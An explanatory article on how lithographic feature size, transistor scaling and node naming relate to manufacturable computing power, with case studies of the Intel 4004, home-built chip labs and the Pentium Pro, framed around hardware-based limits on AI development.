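# Transistor feature size, lithography and the computing power that can be manufactured

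## How the smallest printable feature limits what a chip can compute

A computer chip is a piece of silicon that carries an electronic circuit made mostly of transistors, tiny switches that do the arithmetic and hold the data. Manufacturers print the transistors by lithography, shining light through or off a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive layer on the silicon. The feature size of a process is the width of the smallest line or gap it prints reliably, measured in micrometres (µm) or nanometres (nm), where 1 µm is 1,000 nm. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had features of 10 µm. On the most advanced chips of 2026, the narrowest metal lines are a little over 10 nm wide.

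Feature size roughly determines how many transistors fit on a chip of a given area. For about thirty years it also largely determined how fast they switched and how much power they drew, so a factory that printed finer lines got more computing out of every piece of silicon. The United States restricts exports of chips and chip-making machines partly by feature size, and some proposals for slowing or halting the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would restrict hardware in the same way. How well these restrictions work depends on how closely feature size, transistor count and computing power are linked, and that link has weakened over fifty years.

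### Printing a transistor

A transistor has two regions of treated silicon, the source and the drain, with a channel between them. Its gate is an electrode that sits over the channel on a thin layer of insulator. A voltage on the gate lets current flow through the channel, and removing the voltage almost stops it. Engineers can wire transistors into logic because the output of one can drive the gate of the next. Four transistors make a circuit whose output is off only when both inputs are on, and copies of that circuit are enough to build an adder, a multiplier or a whole processor. The distance from source to drain is the gate length, and transistors with shorter gates generally switch faster.

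Chips are made on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that will yield many of them. The factory coats the wafer with resist, a film that light alters chemically. *Lithography principles*, by the Dutch machine builder ASML, describes the next machine as essentially a projection system whose optics shrink the mask's pattern and focus it on the wafer. The machine then moves the wafer slightly and prints another copy. Older machines are called steppers because of this movement. In the stepper described in TU Delft's *ASML Stepper PAS5500/80*, the mask is a quartz plate with a chrome pattern five times larger than the printed image, and each exposure covers one die, the rectangle that will become a single chip.

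A developer then washes away the exposed resist (with some resists, the unexposed part). Where the surface is bare, the factory etches it, deposits material on it or implants atoms that change how the silicon conducts. It then strips the remaining resist and begins the next layer, which must align with the previous one. In RIT's *ASML Stepper* (2022), the operating procedure for a 1990s machine at the Rochester Institute of Technology, the first step is to etch alignment marks about 120 nm deep into the wafer. These marks let the machine align one layer with another to within 50 nm.

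Only some layers of a chip carry the finest patterns. *Three decades of PAS 5500* (Hofman, 2021) follows one PAS 5500 stepper that the memory maker Micron bought in the 1990s for the critical layers of its best chips. As sharper machines arrived, Micron moved its older steppers to less demanding layers and later sold them. A factory's smallest feature size therefore depends on its best machines, while older machines print much of the rest of the chip.

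Engineers usually rate a lithography machine by its half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next in the densest grid it can print. They use a dense grid because the optics set a hard limit on how closely lines can be packed. An isolated line has no such sharp limit, and its minimum width depends on how consistently the factory can control that width.

### The resolution formula

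The limit for a given machine comes from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML writes with CD (critical dimension) for the smallest feature:

smallest feature = k1 × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect and focus. It equals n × sin θ, where θ is the angle between the cone's axis and its edge, and n is the refractive index of whatever fills the gap between lens and wafer (1 for air). k1 is a number without units that combines the effects of everything else in the process, including the resist, the shape of the illumination, corrections to the mask, and how tightly the factory controls focus and exposure. It cannot physically go below 0.25.

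That floor follows from diffraction. A grid of lines with pitch p splits the light into separate beams, and the sines of neighbouring beams' angles differ by λ/p. To form an image of the grid, the lens has to collect at least two neighbouring beams, because one beam alone lights the wafer evenly and leaves no pattern. The sines differ most, by 2 × NA, when the two beams enter at opposite edges of the lens's cone. So λ/p can be at most 2 × NA, which makes the smallest possible pitch λ/(2 × NA) and the smallest half-pitch 0.25 × λ/NA. Real factories stay above this floor because close to it, small drifts in focus or exposure ruin the pattern.

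Mercury lamps emitting 365 nm light, known as the i-line, printed the leading chips of the mid-1990s. The Rochester stepper has an NA of up to 0.60 and a resolution of 350 nm. Dividing 365 nm by 0.60 gives 608 nm, so its k1 is about 0.58. The Delft stepper, with an NA of 0.48, prints 500 nm, a k1 of 0.66. The stepper on the *NanoFab Tool* page of NIST, the US standards institute, prints 280 nm at an NA of 0.60, a k1 of 0.46. ASML's current mercury-lamp machine, the *TWINSCAN XT:400L*, prints 220 nm. These four machines use the same wavelength but differ in resolution by a factor of more than two, so a regulator who knew only the wavelength would know little about a machine's resolution.

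Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines replaced the lamp with lasers, first at 248 nm and then at 193 nm. In air the NA cannot exceed 1, because it equals the sine of an angle. Immersion lithography raises this limit by putting a layer of water, which has a refractive index of about 1.44 at 193 nm, between the lens and the wafer. According to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*, the company's best DUV optics reach an NA of 1.35. With a k1 of 0.28, the smallest dense feature is then 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or 40 nm.

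Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Most materials, including lenses, absorb this light, so the machines use mirrors in a vacuum, each with more than 100 thin layers that together reflect it. These mirrors have a lower NA than an immersion lens. The NA was 0.33 in the first production machines, which print features of about 13 nm, and is 0.55 in the newer "High NA" type. ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B* page lists 8 nm for the High NA machine and features 1.7 times smaller in a single exposure, which matches the ratio of the two NAs (0.55/0.33 = 1.67). Intel accepted its first EXE:5200B in December 2025 and planned to begin trial production with it in 2027 (van Gerven, 2025, *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML's EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner*).

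| Machine | λ (nm) | NA | λ/NA (nm) | k1 in use | Smallest dense feature (nm) | Floor at k1 = 0.25 (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury lamp, mid-1990s | 365 | 0.60 | 608 | 0.58 | 350 | 152 |
| Immersion DUV | 193 | 1.35 | 143 | 0.28 | 40 | 36 |
| EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 41 | 0.32 | 13 | 10 |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 | 0.55 | 25 | 0.33 | 8 | 6 |

Resolution improved almost ninefold between the mercury lamp and immersion. The wider aperture contributed a factor of 2.25, the lower k1 about 2, and the shorter wavelength 1.9. With EUV, the entire improvement came from the wavelength, which became 14 times shorter, while the NA fell to about a quarter of the immersion value and k1 got slightly worse. The table also shows that immersion is already used at 40 nm, close to its floor of 36 nm. A chipmaker with immersion machines that wants finer patterns has to use multi-patterning, which builds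 one dense layer out of several exposures or added process steps, as the Chinese manufacturer SMIC did for its 7 nm chips.

### Moore's law

Finer lines let a manufacturer put more transistors on a chip. The best-known description of that growth, Gordon Moore's *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), predates the microprocessor. Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, made an economic argument. Putting more components on one chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them. Past some point, however, the cost per component rises, because a bigger circuit has more places to fail and the share of working chips drops. At any given time, some number of components minimizes this cost. In 1965 it was about 50. Moore observed that this number had been doubling roughly every year and expected it to keep doing so for at least ten years, reaching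 65,000 in 1975. He based this projection on only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965* account.

Moore's forecast of 65,000 components on a chip by 1975 did not depend on finer printing. He calculated that the tolerances already in use allowed transistors to sit two-thousandths of an inch (about 50 µm) apart, or a quarter of a million per square inch. At that density, 65,000 components would fit in a quarter of a square inch, and wafers were already an inch or more across. The obstacles were wasted space and low yield.

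Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, split the 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into three parts in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). Larger dies contributed a factor of about 20. Finer lines and spaces contributed about 32, as line widths fell from some 25 µm on the first integrated circuits of 1961 to 5 µm. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called circuit and device cleverness, mainly giving less of the surface to isolation and wiring and more to working components. Of the sixteen doublings in the total, feature size accounts for five, die area for a little over four, and design for between six and seven.

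Moore expected the first two trends to continue, but he thought better design could contribute at most another factor of four because the densest memory chips of 1975 wasted so little space. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years by the end of the decade. Doubling every year gives a factor of about 1,000 in ten years, compared with 32 for doubling every two years. The slower rate is what people now usually mean by Moore's law. It also left the industry much more dependent on lithography than it had been in its first fifteen years.

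### Dennard scaling

A transistor count does not measure how fast the transistors run or how hot they get. Moore had already remarked in his 1965 article that smaller structures could run faster for the same power per unit of area. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM explained why in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974). They considered what happens to a transistor if every length in it shrinks by the same factor, called s here and κ in the paper.

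Scaling a transistor down by a factor s involves three changes. All dimensions fall to 1/s of their old value, including vertical ones such as the thickness of the gate insulator. All voltages also fall to 1/s. The concentration of dopants, the impurity atoms that set how the silicon conducts, rises by a factor of s, so that the electrically depleted zones around the source and drain shrink in proportion. Since voltage and distance fall together, the electric field inside the transistor stays the same, and the electrons move at the same speed over a shorter distance.

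The current takes one more step. It is proportional to the channel's width divided by its length, times the square of the voltage, divided by the insulator's thickness. Width over length does not change. The voltage term falls by s², the thinner insulator gives back a factor of s, and the current ends up at 1/s. The rest is multiplication:

| Quantity | How it follows | Change | With s = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
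| Area per transistor | length × width | 1/s² | 0.51 |
| Transistors per mm² | inverse of area | s² | 1.96 |
| Capacitance (charge needed per volt) | area / insulator thickness | 1/s | 0.71 |
| Switching delay | capacitance × voltage / current | 1/s | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | voltage × current | 1/s² | 0.51 |
| Power per mm² | power per transistor × transistors per mm² | 1 | 1 |

Features usually shrink by a factor s of 1.4 from one manufacturing generation to the next. Each step gave twice as many transistors in the same area, running 1.4 times as fast and producing the same total heat. The number of switching events per second in a square millimetre therefore grew by s³, or 2.7 times, per generation. Because the power stayed level, the energy of each event fell by the same factor. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) derives this result from the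 stored charge.

The IBM team also built transistors with a conventional gate insulator 100 nm thick and others with one of 20 nm, a fivefold reduction that corresponds to shrinking the channel from 5 µm to 1 µm. When the smaller device's voltage and current scales were reduced by five, the two sets of curves were nearly the same. Dennard and colleagues attributed the exact match in current to luck, because their measurement of channel length was uncertain and, according to better data, electrons moved about ten percent less freely in the more heavily doped silicon. But the threshold voltage, at which the transistor turns on, fell by a factor of five as predicted.

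"Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions" (1974) also describes what fails to scale. A wire that shrinks by a factor of s in every dimension has s times the resistance, so a signal takes as long as before to cross a long connection, even though the transistors at either end are faster. A second problem looked minor at the time. A transistor below its threshold voltage still leaks a little, and the leakage falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops, at a rate that depends on temperature and not on size. Lowering the threshold by a factor of s leaves less voltage to shut the transistor off, so leakage rises steeply. The paper noted this as a concern for memory chips. Thirty years later, it was a main reason the scaling rule stopped working, around the 90 nm generation.

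The benefit also depended on lowering the voltage, which lithography cannot do by itself. According to the National Research Council, the industry kept chips at 5 volts in the late 1980s and early 1990s to suit the systems around them, while features shrank from 2 µm to 0.5 µm. The Council's formula for power density is gates per unit area × capacitance per gate × clock rate × voltage squared. If the voltage stays fixed and the clock rate rises only in proportion to the shrink, power density grows as the square of the shrink factor, so a fourfold shrink multiplies it by sixteen.

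### Why a "3 nm" chip has nothing 3 nm wide

A process node is the name of a manufacturing generation, such as 28 nm or 7 nm. The name used to refer to a measurable length on the chip. Samuel Moore explains in *The Node Is Nonsense* (IEEE Spectrum, 2020) that gate length and metal half-pitch were about the same for a long time, and the node was named after that length. Each generation shrank both by about 30 percent, which roughly halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

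The two lengths began to diverge in the mid-1990s, when chipmakers shrank gates faster than wiring to increase speed. The 130 nm node, for example, had 70 nm gates. Then leakage became a problem in very short gates, and gate length nearly stopped falling. Engineers turned to other methods, such as straining the silicon so that charge moves through it more easily and, later, shaping the channel into a thin upright fin with the gate wrapped around three sides. Intel's first process with fins, in 2011, was called 22 nm, but none of its main dimensions was 22 nm. Its gates were 26 nm long, its half-pitch was 40 nm and its fins were 8 nm wide. Paolo Gargini, an Intel veteran who chairs the IEEE's industry roadmap, told Samuel Moore that by then the node number had "absolutely no meaning". Chipmakers had kept reducing it by 30 percent each generation out of habit.

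Two distances still describe a process fairly well. The gate pitch is the smallest distance from one transistor's gate to the next, and the metal pitch is the smallest distance from one wire to the next. Their product is a rough lower bound on the area of a transistor. The IEEE roadmap put "5 nm" chips at a gate pitch of 48 nm and a metal pitch of 36 nm. Half that metal pitch is 18 nm, and EDACafe (2020) quotes the roadmap group as saying that, under the correct definition, the industry was in its 18 nm generation that year.

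A more recent example is N3E, the main "3 nm" process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) gives a gate pitch of 48 nm, a metal pitch of 23 nm and a calculated density of about 216 million transistors per square millimetre in the most compact logic. That is about 4,600 square nanometres per transistor, the area of a square 68 nm on a side. The half-pitch of the wiring, 11.5 nm, is already a little finer than the 13 nm that a standard EUV machine is rated to print in one exposure. The density figure applies only to logic. The cell that holds one bit of on-chip memory is the same size in N3E as in TSMC's "5 nm" process, and because such memory takes up a large part of many chips, this limits how much they can shrink.

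Intel's newest generation, Intel 18A, is named for a length of 18 ångströms, or 1.8 nm, but its gate and metal pitches are no smaller than those of Intel 3, the generation before it. The gate pitch stayed at 50 nm and the finest metal pitch grew from 30 to 32 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* (2025). Intel (2026) confirms the 50 nm figure. Density still rose by about 30 percent, mostly because Intel moved the power wiring to the back of the wafer and adopted a transistor whose gate surrounds the channel on all sides. These changes let the standard building block of its densest logic shrink from 210 to 160 nm in height, which at a constant gate pitch increases density by a factor of 1.31. The looser wiring is also easier to print. EUV can print two of the lowest wiring layers directly, which reduces the number of masks they need by up to 44 percent, according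 to a technology brief from Intel (2026).

Node names will probably drift further from physical dimensions. The Belgian research centre imec expects gate pitch to stop shrinking in 2030 while node names continue down to 0.3 nm by 2038, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. A law that names a node in nanometres therefore has to define what the number measures, or the marketing departments of the companies it regulates will decide.

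### From feature size to a year's output

What a factory adds to the world's computing power in a year is a product of four terms:

computing power made per year = wafers × dies per wafer × yield × FLOP/s per die

Yield is the share of dies that work. FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations per second, where a floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Feature size affects all four terms, but in very different ways.

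Printing the same design with smaller features increases both the number of dies that fit on a wafer and the fraction that work, as an example with round, invented numbers shows. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², equal to 88 dies of 800 mm², but only about 65 fit because the wafer is round and partial dies at the edge are wasted. Suppose fatal defects occur at random, with an average of 0.1 per square centimetre. The probability that a die has none is e^−(area × defect density), here e^−0.8, or 45 percent, which leaves 29 good dies. If the same design is printed with lines finer by a factor of 1.4, each die covers 400 mm². About 143 dies then fit and 67 percent of them work, so the wafer produces 96 good dies. Doubling the density more than triples the output because more dies fit and each is less likely to contain a fatal defect.

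This estimate assumes that defects stay as rare as before, which may not hold because finer patterns are vulnerable to smaller specks of dirt and a new process tends to start out with more faults than a mature one. If the defect density doubles along with the shrink, yield stays at 45 percent and the gain drops to 2.2 times. Moore wrote in 1975 that much work would be needed to keep improving defect densities as devices got smaller. Manufacturers recover some of the loss by selling dies with the faulty blocks switched off, which the simple formula ignores.

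FLOP/s per die is the number of arithmetic units on the die, times the operations each completes per clock cycle, times the clock rate. A designer who keeps the die at 800 mm² after the shrink has twice as many transistors for arithmetic units. While Dennard's rule held, the clock rate also rose by a factor of 1.4, so the same area did about 2.7 times the arithmetic for no more power. After the rule failed, a shrink still doubled the transistors, but the clock rate could no longer rise as before without using more power, and heat began to limit how many transistors could work at once. FLOP/s per die also depends on design choices unrelated to printing. A multiplier for short, imprecise numbers takes far fewer transistors than one for long numbers, and a chip that uses its area for multipliers will do more arithmetic than a general-purpose processor from the same production line.

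The number of wafers a factory can process depends mostly on money and floor space, but finer features also reduce it because each wafer has to pass through the machines more often. WikiChip Fuse estimated that TSMC's first "3 nm" process used 25 EUV layers, nearly 80 percent more than its "5 nm" process, and that N3E cut the number to 19. Van Gerven reports that the High-NA machine Intel accepted exposes 175 wafers an hour. At that rate, one machine doing every EUV layer would finish seven wafers an hour with 25 layers and about nine with 19. Around 2000, much of the industry also moved from 200 mm to 300 mm wafers, which gave 2.25 times as much silicon per wafer, whatever the feature size.

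## Intel's 4004: a processor made with 10-micrometre features

Intel announced the 4004 in November 1971 and advertised it as a computer on a chip. The processor had about 2,300 transistors on a die of 3.0 by 4.0 mm, ran at up to 740 kHz and handled 4 bits at a time, enough for one decimal digit. Intel had developed it for Busicom, a Japanese maker of desktop calculators. Aspray (1997), in *The Intel 4004 Microprocessor*, shows that engineers at several companies had already thought of putting a computer on a chip. He quotes Federico Faggin, who led the engineering work at Intel, as saying the open question was when the technology would make it economical.

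### Masks cut by hand

Three draftsmen drew the layout in coloured pencil on plastic film at 500 times its actual size, as Faggin, Hoff and colleagues recall in *History of 4004*. At that scale the die measured 1.5 by 2 metres and a 10 µm line was 5 mm wide, large enough to draw and cut easily by hand. Using the drawing as a guide, workers cut the pattern of each of the six layers into rubylith, a clear film with a red coating that peels off. A camera reduced each sheet to ten times the size of the chip. A second camera reduced it to actual size and copied it side by side to fill a mask as large as the wafer, 2 inches (51 mm) across.

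An operator then lined up the mask with the layer below through a microscope. The factory pressed the mask against the resist and exposed the whole wafer at once with a mercury lamp, as the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Contact Aligner* (2022) describes. The image is the mask's shadow, so the Rayleigh formula for lenses does not apply. The shadow's edge blurs by roughly the square root of the product of the wavelength and the gap between mask and wafer. With no gap beyond the thickness of the resist, contact printing could resolve about 0.5 µm, according to the museum's *Proximity Aligner and Projection Aligner* (2022). Proximity printing, which holds the mask 10 to 20 µm above the wafer, resolved about 4 µm. Either method could print 10 µm features, but proximity machines went on sale only in 1974, so Intel almost certainly made the first 4004s by contact printing.

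Contact printing could therefore resolve lines about twenty times narrower than those on the 4004. Dirt was probably a bigger obstacle to finer, denser chips than optics. Particles caught between mask and wafer ruined chips and scratched the mask, which then printed the same flaw on every later wafer. Texas Instruments bought masks by the truckload and threw them away after six to ten uses, according to Burbank (1999), in *The Near Impossibility of Making a Microchip*. Burbank's yield figures for contact printing allow a rough estimate of how many fatal defects there were, using the formula yield = e^−(area × defect density):

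| Chip | Area (mm²) | Yield | Implied fatal defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small logic chip, mid-1970s | 1.1 | 75% | 27 |
| Four-function calculator, mid-1970s | 12.6 | 30% | 10 |
| Intel 8086, 1978 | about 26 | 20% | 6 |

The numbers in the last column differ because defects cluster instead of falling purely at random, which spares more of the large chips than the formula predicts, and because the three products came from different production lines. The calculator chip had nearly the same area as the 4004, so its 30 percent yield is a reasonable guess for the processor too. That may be too high, because the Chip History Center's *Perkin Elmer* page puts typical yields of the time at 10 or 20 percent, and often nearer zero. A 2-inch wafer has room for about 135 dies of 12 mm², so a 30 percent yield would give about 40 working processors.

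### Why 4 bits, 16 pins and separate memory

The 4004 was 4 bits wide because Intel's customer, Busicom, needed chips for a calculator. A calculator works through a number one decimal digit at a time, and a decimal digit fits in 4 bits. Busicom had proposed seven specialised chips. Ted Hoff, an engineer at Intel, replaced them with a small general-purpose processor and moved much of the complexity into programs stored in memory.

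Cost determined the number of pins. Hoff recalled in the Computer History Museum's oral history *Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor on their contributions to the Intel 4004* (2006) that a 40-pin package would have cost about $5, when the target price for a whole chip was around $6. Intel used 16 pins, and only four of them carried data. Sending a 12-bit address over four wires takes three clock cycles, fetching an 8-bit instruction takes two more, and executing it takes another three. At 740,000 cycles per second, these eight cycles allow 92,500 instructions per second. With enough pins to send the address in one cycle and the instruction in another, the same transistors could have run about 1.6 times as many. Rockwell's competing PPS-4, which came in a 42-pin package, is some evidence for this. According to Faggin in *The Birth Of The Microprocessor*, it used an older type of transistor but matched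 the speed of Intel's chips by doing more in parallel.

Intel had to put memory on separate chips because of both transistor density and defects. The calculator needed 80 bytes of working memory, or 640 bits, and Intel's memory cell took three transistors per bit. Putting those 1,920 transistors on the processor would have nearly doubled its size. By Burbank's figures, doubling a 12 mm² die halves the number that fit on a wafer and cuts the yield from about 30 to 20 percent, so each wafer would have produced a third as many good chips. The calculator's programs took up a kilobyte of permanent memory on four more chips.

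The 4004 used p-channel transistors, in which the current consists of holes (gaps left by missing electrons) that move through silicon two to three times more slowly than electrons do. Its silicon gates, however, were an advance on the older aluminium ones. In the older process, the factory made the source and drain first and then laid the aluminium gate on top, with a wide overlap to allow for misalignment. Silicon survives the heat of the doping step, so a silicon gate can be laid first and shield the channel while the source and drain form on either side, already aligned with the gate. This saved a lot of area without finer printing. Texas Instruments designed an aluminium-gate version of Intel's next processor, the 8008, that was more than twice as large. According to Faggin and colleagues, the customer reported that the Texas Instruments chip never fully worked.

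Intel's process engineers had promised a clock rate of 1 MHz, but Faggin settled for less, partly because insisting on 1 MHz would have lowered the yield. At 1 MHz the chip would have added decimal numbers at 80 microseconds per digit, as fast as the IBM 1620 computer that Stanford rented for $2,500 a month in the early 1960s.

A computer built from other chips of the time could be faster than the 4004. In the Computer History Museum interview, Hoff put the price of a 4004 at $20 or $30 and estimated that about $100 worth of standard logic chips would make a processor 10 to 100 times faster. Those chips held only a few gates each, but they used a faster kind of transistor, and a designer could use as many chips as the budget allowed. A law that limited chips to the feature size of 1971 would therefore not have limited computers to the 4004's 92,500 instructions per second.

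### An H100 at 10 µm

The 4004 had 2,300 transistors in 12 mm², or about 190 per square millimetre. Each took up, on average, a square 72 µm on a side, not far from the 50 µm spacing that Moore had thought feasible in 1965. On TSMC's N3E process the equivalent square is 68 nm on a side, though that figure covers only the most compact logic, while the 4004's covers the whole die. The squares are about 7 line widths across on the 4004 and 6 on N3E, so nearly all of the millionfold gain in density over half a century came from narrower lines.

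Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on 814 mm². At the 4004's density, they would cover about 420 m², the area of 35 million 4004s or a square 20 metres on a side. A determined government could pay for that much silicon, but the machine would be useless for several reasons.

At 6 to 10 fatal defects per square centimetre, 420 m² of silicon would contain 25 to 40 million defects, so nobody could make it in one piece. The builder would have to cut the silicon into small dies, test them and connect the good ones. At 40 good dies per wafer, 35 million good dies would take about 875,000 wafers.

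Signals would cross the machine slowly because of the resistance and capacitance of the wires on the chip. An aluminium wire 10 µm wide and 1 µm thick, over 1 µm of oxide, has a resistance of roughly 54,000 ohms over 20 metres and a capacitance of about 7 nanofarads. The delay is usually estimated as half the product of the two, which here is 0.2 milliseconds, or around 140 of the 4004's 1,350-nanosecond clock cycles. The speed of light is no obstacle at such a low clock rate, since light covers 20 metres in under 70 nanoseconds. Amplifiers along the wire would shorten the delay considerably, as would cables between packaged chips, but then every signal would have to pass through the limited number of pins on a package.

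Even if signals travelled instantly, the transistors would be too slow. The H100 runs at about 1.8 GHz, roughly 2,500 times the 4004's clock rate of 740 kHz. At the 4004's rate, the same circuit would perform 0.4 trillion FLOP/s instead of 990 trillion. Matching one H100 would take 2,500 of these machines and about a square kilometre of silicon.

Power is the worst problem. WikiChip lists the 4004 at 1 W, so 35 million of them would draw 35 MW, compared with 700 W for an H100. Enough 4004s to match one H100's speed would draw nearly 90 GW. The 1 W is probably a rated maximum, but even at half that, the total would be over 40 GW, the output of about forty large nuclear reactors.

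Banning features smaller than 10 µm would rule out modern AI, and even a buyer with unlimited money could not get around the limit by using more silicon. It is harder to determine who could make chips within the limit and how easily they could move to smaller features.

### Ten micrometres in a garage

Sam Zeloof, then a university student, made chips with 10 µm gates in his garage in 2021. His *Second IC* lists a hotplate, a tube furnace, a lithography apparatus, a microscope and a vacuum chamber for depositing metal. He also inspected the results with an electron microscope, which a friend had found broken. They got it working with $1,000, some know-how and a lot of time, according to PC Perspective's *At 22 Sam Zeloof Has Hand Built A 1200 Transistor Chip* (2022). Most of his chemicals are available from supermarkets or online shops, but suppliers would not ship photoresist to a private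 address, and he had been experimenting with a 1950s recipe for making his own.

Zeloof's transistors were in some ways better than Intel's. They were n-channel and worked with modern 2.5 and 3.3 volt logic, where the 4004 needed 15 volts. Each chip was a grid of 100 transistors, and twelve such chips were made on one piece of silicon, so the headline about a 1,200-transistor chip is misleading. Hackaday's *The Zeloof Z2 Intergrated Circuit Has 100 Transistors* (2021) contrasts the 100-transistor chip with his first, made in 2018, which had six.

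Zeloof eventually made 15 of the 100-transistor chips and knew of one that worked completely. If one in 15 is typical and transistors fail independently, each transistor works about 97 percent of the time, and the chance that all 2,300 in a 4004 work is around 1 in 10^27. This estimate is too pessimistic, because he had not tested every chip and real defects cluster. But even if one chip in three had worked, the same calculation puts the odds of a working 4004 at about one in a hundred billion. Printing 10 µm features at home is feasible, but making a processor with them takes a far cleaner process than Zeloof's was in 2021. He also started from wafers that a commercial factory had already coated with gate insulator and silicon (25 of them for $45 on eBay), so he avoided the most delicate steps and did not have to handle a toxic, explosive gas.

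Hacker Fab, a project that began at Carnegie Mellon University in 2023, has since made the equipment easier to copy by publishing designs for home-built chip-making tools. Its stepper costs about $3,000 in parts, while a commercial tool for similar work costs several hundred thousand dollars. *A low-cost, open-source maskless photolithography stepper for microfabrication* (Gonzalez, Bourcart and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A digital projector with a near-ultraviolet LED replaces the mask, and a microscope objective shrinks the projector's image to 1.04 by 0.58 mm on the wafer, with a resolution of under 2 µm. A die the size of the 4004 would need at least 21 exposures per layer, which the software can align and stitch together.

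By March 2026 there were seven such labs, according to Hacker Fab. The University of Waterloo's *Waterloo Hacker Fab* aims to make n-channel chips with 10 µm gates from start to finish in 24 hours. Hacker Fab (2024) gave the project's target as a complete lab, costing under $10,000, that could make chips with 1,000 transistors at 10 µm, less than half the number in a 4004. Zeloof's company instead writes its patterns with an electron beam, and had around 84 employees in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Atomic Semi rebrands as Fab2 and shifts operations to Texas*. An electron beam draws very fine lines, but a single step on a small chip can take far longer than an EUV machine needs for a whole wafer.

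A rule that let individuals make chips at 10 µm and no finer would be hard to enforce through equipment, because the same $3,000 projector prints both 10 µm and 2 µm. But breaking the rule would gain them little. Printing at 2 µm gives 25 times the density, and an H100's transistors would still cover 17 m². A regulator also could not expect to stop people building processors altogether, because they can be built without fabricating chips. A later update to IEEE Spectrum's *Chip Hall of Fame Intel 4004 Microprocessor* (2018) notes that enthusiasts made a working 4004 from individual components in 2023.

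Individuals can get computing power much more easily from factory-made chips than by making their own. Faggin and colleagues report that by the mid-1990s the industry was making a few billion microcontrollers (small processors for appliances and machines) every year. A discarded phone is many thousands of times faster than anything a home lab can produce. A feature-size rule meant to bind individuals would therefore have to cover owning and selling existing chips, which would mean finding and collecting billions of small objects from people's homes.

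## The Pentium Pro and the ASCI Red supercomputer at 0.35 micrometres

Intel began selling the Pentium Pro in November 1995, twenty-four years after the 4004. The fastest version had about 5.5 million transistors on a 196 mm² die, ran at 200 MHz and had 0.35 µm features, 28.6 times narrower than the 4004's. A year later, ASCI Red used more than seven thousand of these processors to become the first computer to pass a trillion FLOP/s on a standard test.

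### Printing 0.35 µm

Steppers, whose masks never touch the wafer, had replaced contact printing for fine patterns. Most companies printed their first 0.35 µm chips with mercury-lamp steppers, whose 365 nm light has a wavelength slightly longer than the features. According to *Process optimization for 0.35-um i-line lithography* (1994), a chip could need as many as twenty printed layers, but most of the difficulty lay in printing the gates and the contacts, which are the holes through which the wiring reaches the transistors. Even with advanced resists, the gate layer needed an antireflective coating on top of the resist and modified illumination. Modified illumination usually means lighting the mask at an angle, which sends two neighbouring beams through opposite edges of the lens and brings k1 closer to its lower limit.

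The alternative was 248 nm DUV light. At the same numerical aperture of 0.60, a 248 nm machine prints 350 nm at a k1 of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for the lamp, which gives the factory much more room for error. According to Gwennap, in *Microprocessors Lead the Way to 0.35 Microns*, Intel, IBM and Digital were leading the move to DUV in 1995, while other companies stayed with the lamp for one more generation. DUV required new machines and new resists, because the old resists did not react to the shorter wavelength. Factories could keep their lamp steppers for the less demanding layers. *A symmetric 0.25 µm CMOS technology for low-power, high-performance ASIC applications* (1995), from Bell Labs, described a process that used 248 nm light on every layer. Printing 250 nm with that light at an aperture of 0.60 requires a k1 of about 0.6, so it was roughly as hard as printing 350 nm with the lamp.

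Even in 1995, experts could disagree about which factories had reached 0.35 µm. In March, Gwennap's *Pentium is First CPU to Reach 0.35 Micron* credited Intel with shipping the first such microprocessor. Four months later he corrected himself, because NEC and IBM had both reached 0.35 µm in late 1994. IBM had called its process 0.5 µm and only later disclosed that its transistors measured 0.33 µm. Other companies quoted the effective channel length, which is shorter than the gate as drawn, and this made their processes sound finer. Density also varied among processes with nearly the same gate length. Gwennap estimated that IBM's chips could shrink by 40 percent if IBM redesigned them for Intel's process, which had much tighter wiring.

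### What 5.5 million transistors bought

The Pentium Pro had about 2,400 times as many transistors as the 4004. It worked on 32 bits at a time instead of 4 and had a floating-point unit, which the 4004 lacked. Intel (1998) explains that this unit could deliver one result per clock cycle by interleaving additions with the slower multiplications. At 200 MHz, that gives a peak of 200 million FLOP/s.

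Many of the other transistors kept the arithmetic units busy. The processor broke each instruction into simpler steps, held them in a pool and carried out whichever steps already had their data, even if earlier steps were still waiting. This is called out-of-order execution. The chip could complete up to three steps per cycle, of which only one could be a floating-point operation. It also had 16 kilobytes of cache, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data and instructions. At six transistors per bit, the cache took about 800,000 transistors, or a seventh of the total. A second chip in the same package held another 256 or 512 kilobytes of cache.

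The Pentium Pro used many transistors for the amount of arithmetic it could do. The same number of transistors would have made 2,400 copies of the 4004. At 200 MHz and eight cycles per instruction, the copies could have executed 60 billion 4-bit instructions per second, while the Pentium Pro could complete 0.6 billion 32-bit steps per second. The copies would have processed twelve times as many bits. They would have been useless in a personal computer, because ordinary programs do one thing after another and cannot spread their work over 2,400 small processors. Training a neural network suits such a design much better, because it consists mostly of multiplications that can run side by side.

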